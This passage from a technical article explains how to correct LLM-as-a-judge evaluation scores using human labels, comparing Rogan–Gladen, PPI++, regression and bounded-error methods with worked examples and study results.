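Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than that. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favorable case of unlimited judge verdicts and a true accuracy of 50%. None of the seven judges they evaluated against Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

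### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Its refined version is called PPI++:

estimate = human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

The librarian found 70% of the 200 labelled answers correct. The judge passed 72% of those answers (126 correct and 18 incorrect) but only 69.6% of the other 2,000. This suggests that the labelled sample was slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate should be lower than 70%. With λ at 0.57, the 2.4-point difference in pass rates reduces it to 70 − 0.57 × 2.4 = 68.6%. If the judge is too lenient by the same amount on both sets, this does not bias the estimate, because the leniency cancels in the subtraction.

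The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets, and PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise:

λ = n/(n + m) × J × θ(1 − θ) ÷ [p(1 − p)]

where *m* is the number of labelled answers. A useless judge has a J of zero, so λ is zero and the estimate is simply the human average. The Rogan–Gladen formula breaks down in that situation, whereas PPI++ just stops using the judge.

| Method, prompt B (true accuracy 66%) | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
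|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 69.6% | 1.0 points | 68% to 72% |
| Human labels alone | 70.0% | 3.2 points | 64% to 76% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 66.0% | 4.7 points | 57% to 75% |
| PPI++ | 68.6% | 2.6 points | 63% to 74% |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest interval, but it is the only interval that misses the true value. With PPI++, the 200 labels give an estimate about as precise as 300 labels would without it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, for pass/fail labels and large samples, no other standard estimator is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ, and that Rogan–Gladen is always less precise unless the judge is perfect.

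The same paper tested these methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rival models, using a random tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. The 41 to 49 labels alone would have given narrower intervals, of roughly 23 to 26 points. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values between 0.14 and 0.46 on these pairs, so their scores added little information to the labels.

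### One calibration set or one for each candidate

A calibration set is the group of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates from it, so a team could save a lot of labelling by estimating them once, on answers from an old model, and reusing them for every new one. The method also tolerates a difference in accuracy between the calibration answers and the tested answers. In simulations, Lee and colleagues kept the true accuracy of the tested answers at 50% and varied the accuracy of the calibration answers from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen's estimates stayed close to 50%, while those from basic PPI did not.

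Those simulations gave the judge the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. If the judge treats two candidates differently, sharing fails in a way that is easy to see from the algebra. Subtracting one shared correction from the other cancels q₀ and leaves

corrected gap = raw gap ÷ J

A shared correction divides the gap between two raw scores by a positive number less than 1. If the raw scores put the wrong model or prompt ahead, the corrected scores do too, and by a larger margin.

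In the library's example, prompt A is 70% accurate and prompt B is 66% accurate, but the judge's specificity is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. The raw scores put B ahead by 3.6 points. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates for A widens B's lead to 4.5 points, with B at 74.5% and A at 70%. Correcting each score with the judge's error rates for that prompt recovers the true accuracies.

PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that if it uses labels from another candidate, the estimate is unbiased only when λ equals 1 ÷ J, which makes the method equivalent to Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ needs labels for the candidate being measured to have an advantage over Rogan–Gladen.

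Using one calibration set for several domains carries a similar risk. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found that several judges looked well calibrated when results were pooled across domains, even though their calibration drifted substantially within individual domains.

### Fiedler's test on mathematics and biology

Fiedler's May 2026 study shows how large this error can be with real models. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, two models of similar ability, on 1,290 mathematics questions and 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key.

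Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. He treated Qwen as the existing model, which already had labels, and Gemma 3 as the challenger, so the shared correction used Qwen's error rates for both models. The judges had the following J values:

| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
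| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

The next table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. The separate Rogan–Gladen correction used twice as many labels.

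| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
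| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

In biology, the judge, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so Gemma scored 12.7 points below Qwen despite being the better model. Dividing that gap by Qwen's J of 0.382 widened it to about 33 points. Because the shared formula didn't account for the judge rejecting more of Gemma's correct answers, it put Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%, when the true figure was 76.6%.

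Qwen's corrected score was also inaccurate, at 57.7% instead of 71.8%, even though the correction used labels for Qwen's own answers. Given the error rates measured on the calibration questions, Mistral Large should have passed about 88% of Qwen's test answers, but it passed 82.6%. Dividing by J widened that gap from about 5 points to 14.

Applying a separate Rogan–Gladen correction to each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size threefold. With Mistral Large as judge, the PPI++ interval excluded the true value.

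An unlucky split is a likely reason for the overstatement. Because J was so low for Gemma 3, PPI++ gave the judge little weight and relied on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma's lead was probably larger than on the rest. Doubling the labels narrowed the interval to between 9.0 and 19.5 points but didn't bring it closer to the truth, and the extra labels came from the same third. One split can't show how often PPI++ intervals miss the truth, but *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* tested the method on 1,000 splits of the Arena votes and found that its intervals contained the truth about as often as they should.

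Some of the judges' apparent errors may also be justified. Both judges passed 74.6% of Gemma's correct biology answers, which hints that the answers themselves partly explain the failures. The judges had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key credits a correct letter however the model reached it.

### Checking whether sharing is safe

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each candidate and the difference between them, with intervals, before trusting a shared correction. In biology, this check clearly indicated a problem. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero under both judges, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead with high confidence when the models were practically tied.

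One reason is that J can be equal for two candidates that the judge treats very differently. Suppose a judge passes 10 points more of B's answers than of A's, whether they are right or wrong. Its sensitivity for B is 10 points higher and its specificity 10 points lower, so J is the same for both. B still gains 10 points that it didn't earn, and a shared correction divides them by J and makes them more. Fiedler's formula for the error in a candidate's corrected score shows this:

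error = [θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity] ÷ J

Each difference is the candidate's own rate minus the borrowed rate, and J is calculated from the borrowed rates. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed two of the failures that the difference in J missed. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity on mathematics questions was 6.0 points lower for Gemma 3 (interval 2.1 to 9.9). On engineering questions, the same judge's specificity was 15.9 points lower for Gemma 3 (7.3 to 24.5), and the shared correction made a true lead of 1.2 points appear to be 20.8 points.

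Either check requires labels for every candidate, so sharing error rates saves little labeling. A team that has those labels can use PPI++ instead. Sharing makes more sense once a team has shown that a judge's error rates are similar across the kinds of models the team compares.

### Estimating the judge's preferences together with quality

A regression can use all the human and judge scores at once and estimate where the two kinds of grader differ. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out such a method at the UK AI Security Institute. For pairwise verdicts, the model is

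log-odds that a grader prefers the first model = pair effect + grader effect + grader's length slope × difference in length

The pair effect is the general preference for one model over the other. The grader effect is a grader's tendency to choose whichever model is listed first. Each grader, human or AI, has its own length slope. If the librarians' slope is 0.10 per standard deviation of length and the judge's is 0.26, the difference of 0.16 is a preference that the librarians don't share. Useful content that makes longer answers better should raise both slopes, so it mostly cancels out of the difference if both graders respond equally strongly to quality. The length-controlled win rate has no human slope for comparison, so it removes the whole effect of length.

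For scores from 1 to 10, the regression places each answer on a continuous hidden scale and estimates the cut-offs between adjacent scores. It includes a term for each grader's severity, each model's quality and each combination of grader and model. Self-preference appears in the combination terms as the extra credit a judge gives a model from its own family, compared with the other graders.

Unlike a single correction, the regression shows staff why the judge disagrees with people, but it relies on more assumptions. It has to include every feature that matters and describe each effect correctly, for example as a straight line. As in the AlpacaEval adjustment, the length slope absorbs the effect of any missing feature that varies with length. The self-preference terms need other graders that don't favour the same model. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show that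 the method can find biases the researchers added, but not how well it corrects real judges.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adjusts a judge's preference scores for text length and model identity, then applies a PPI correction using human votes.

### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

When human labels are scarce, the estimates of the judge's error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the error rates to set ranges, then finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the observed human and judge labels most probable. The ranges could come from outside knowledge, but the study uses 75% credible intervals calculated from the same human labels, so they narrow as labels accumulate.

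On tests with toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and setting separate limits for each group lowered it by up to about 30%. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, these gains are equivalent to having up to about 10% and 40% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

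The method assumes that the true error rates lie within the limits. A 75% interval misses the true rate about one time in four, so both error rates fall within their limits only a little more than half the time. Shen and colleagues prove that if a team fixes the error rates at wrong values, a bias remains however much data it collects. Their theory doesn't cover limits computed from the same labels as the estimate. The method also measures one model at a time, so a comparison needs labels and limits for each candidate. Reusing one candidate's limits for another would bring back the shared-calibration problem.

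| Method | Labels needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | One set for all candidates | The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every candidate |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | A set for each candidate | The error rates in the labelled sample hold for the rest, and J is well above zero |
| PPI++ | A set for each candidate | The labelled answers are a random sample of that candidate's answers |
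| Regression | Human and judge scores across candidates | The listed features, in the form chosen, describe how graders differ |
| Bounded error rates | A set for each candidate | The true error rates lie within the limits |

### The cost of labels

With 200 labels and 2,000 judged answers for each prompt, PPI++ estimates the difference between the library's two prompts to within about 7 points either way. Narrowing that to 4 points would take more than 700 labels per prompt. Labelling both prompts' answers to the same questions reduces the number of labels needed, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and so has less effect on the difference between them.

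Correcting the judge's scores takes so many human labels that a team choosing between two prompts often doesn't need the judge, especially if its J is low. The judge is more useful when a team compares many versions. The team can use it to discard the clearly bad ones and save the labels for the last two or three, which is better than labeling a handful of outputs from every version.

### Labels have preferences too

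All these methods correct the judge's scores towards the labellers' judgments. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human judgment as the truth and assume that disagreements between people are absent or already settled. If librarians overstate B's pass rate by 5 points because thorough replies look careful, PPI++ will overstate it by 5 points too, and its confidence interval won't reveal the error. Random labelling mistakes make the judge look less accurate than it is and usually shrink the measured gap between the prompts.

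The people who judged AlpacaEval answers clearly preferred detailed ones. If the library is measuring what readers like, its labels should reflect that preference. If it is measuring accuracy, labellers should check each answer against the lending rules instead of giving an overall impression.

The regression in *Skewed Score* estimates a separate severity and length slope for each human grader, which can reveal that one librarian likes long replies much more than the others do. It can't show which librarian is right, so the staff have to decide that from the assistant's purpose, preferably before they see which prompt their decision favours.

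### Labels from before the prompt changed

Human labels collected before a team optimises a prompt may not be valid for correcting the judge's scores afterwards, even if the readers' questions haven't changed. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) explain in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that a new prompt produces different kinds of answers, and the judge's errors depend on the answers as well as the questions. Optimisation makes this problem more likely because it keeps the prompts that the judge scores highly, including those that lead to mistakes the judge overlooks. For example, the old labels might show that the judge catches 90% of mistakes (a specificity of 0.9) when it now catches only 70%.

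One remedy is to reuse the old calibration only after testing it on each new version. The team has a person label a small random sample of the new answers, then subtracts the calibrated judge score from each label. If the average difference is clearly not zero, the old calibration no longer fits.

Landesberg and Narayan tested calibration on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five versions of an assistant. Calibration from the base version also worked for a near-copy, a stronger model and a version with a rewritten prompt. It failed for a version designed to be unhelpful, whose labels were on average 0.31 below the calibrated scores. Including answer length in the calibration improved the ranking of the versions. However, the "true" labels came from GPT-5, so the study doesn't show that the calibration would hold with human labels. The deliberately unhelpful version was also far easier to detect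 than one whose prompt has slowly drifted towards what a judge scores highly.

The test's sensitivity depends on the size of the sample. For a pass/fail judge like the library's, the average difference measured with 100 new labels would have a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a shift of 31 points but not one of 4. A 4-point shift could still change which of two close prompts scores higher, so claiming a small improvement requires fresh labels for both prompts, even if the judge passes the test on a small sample.
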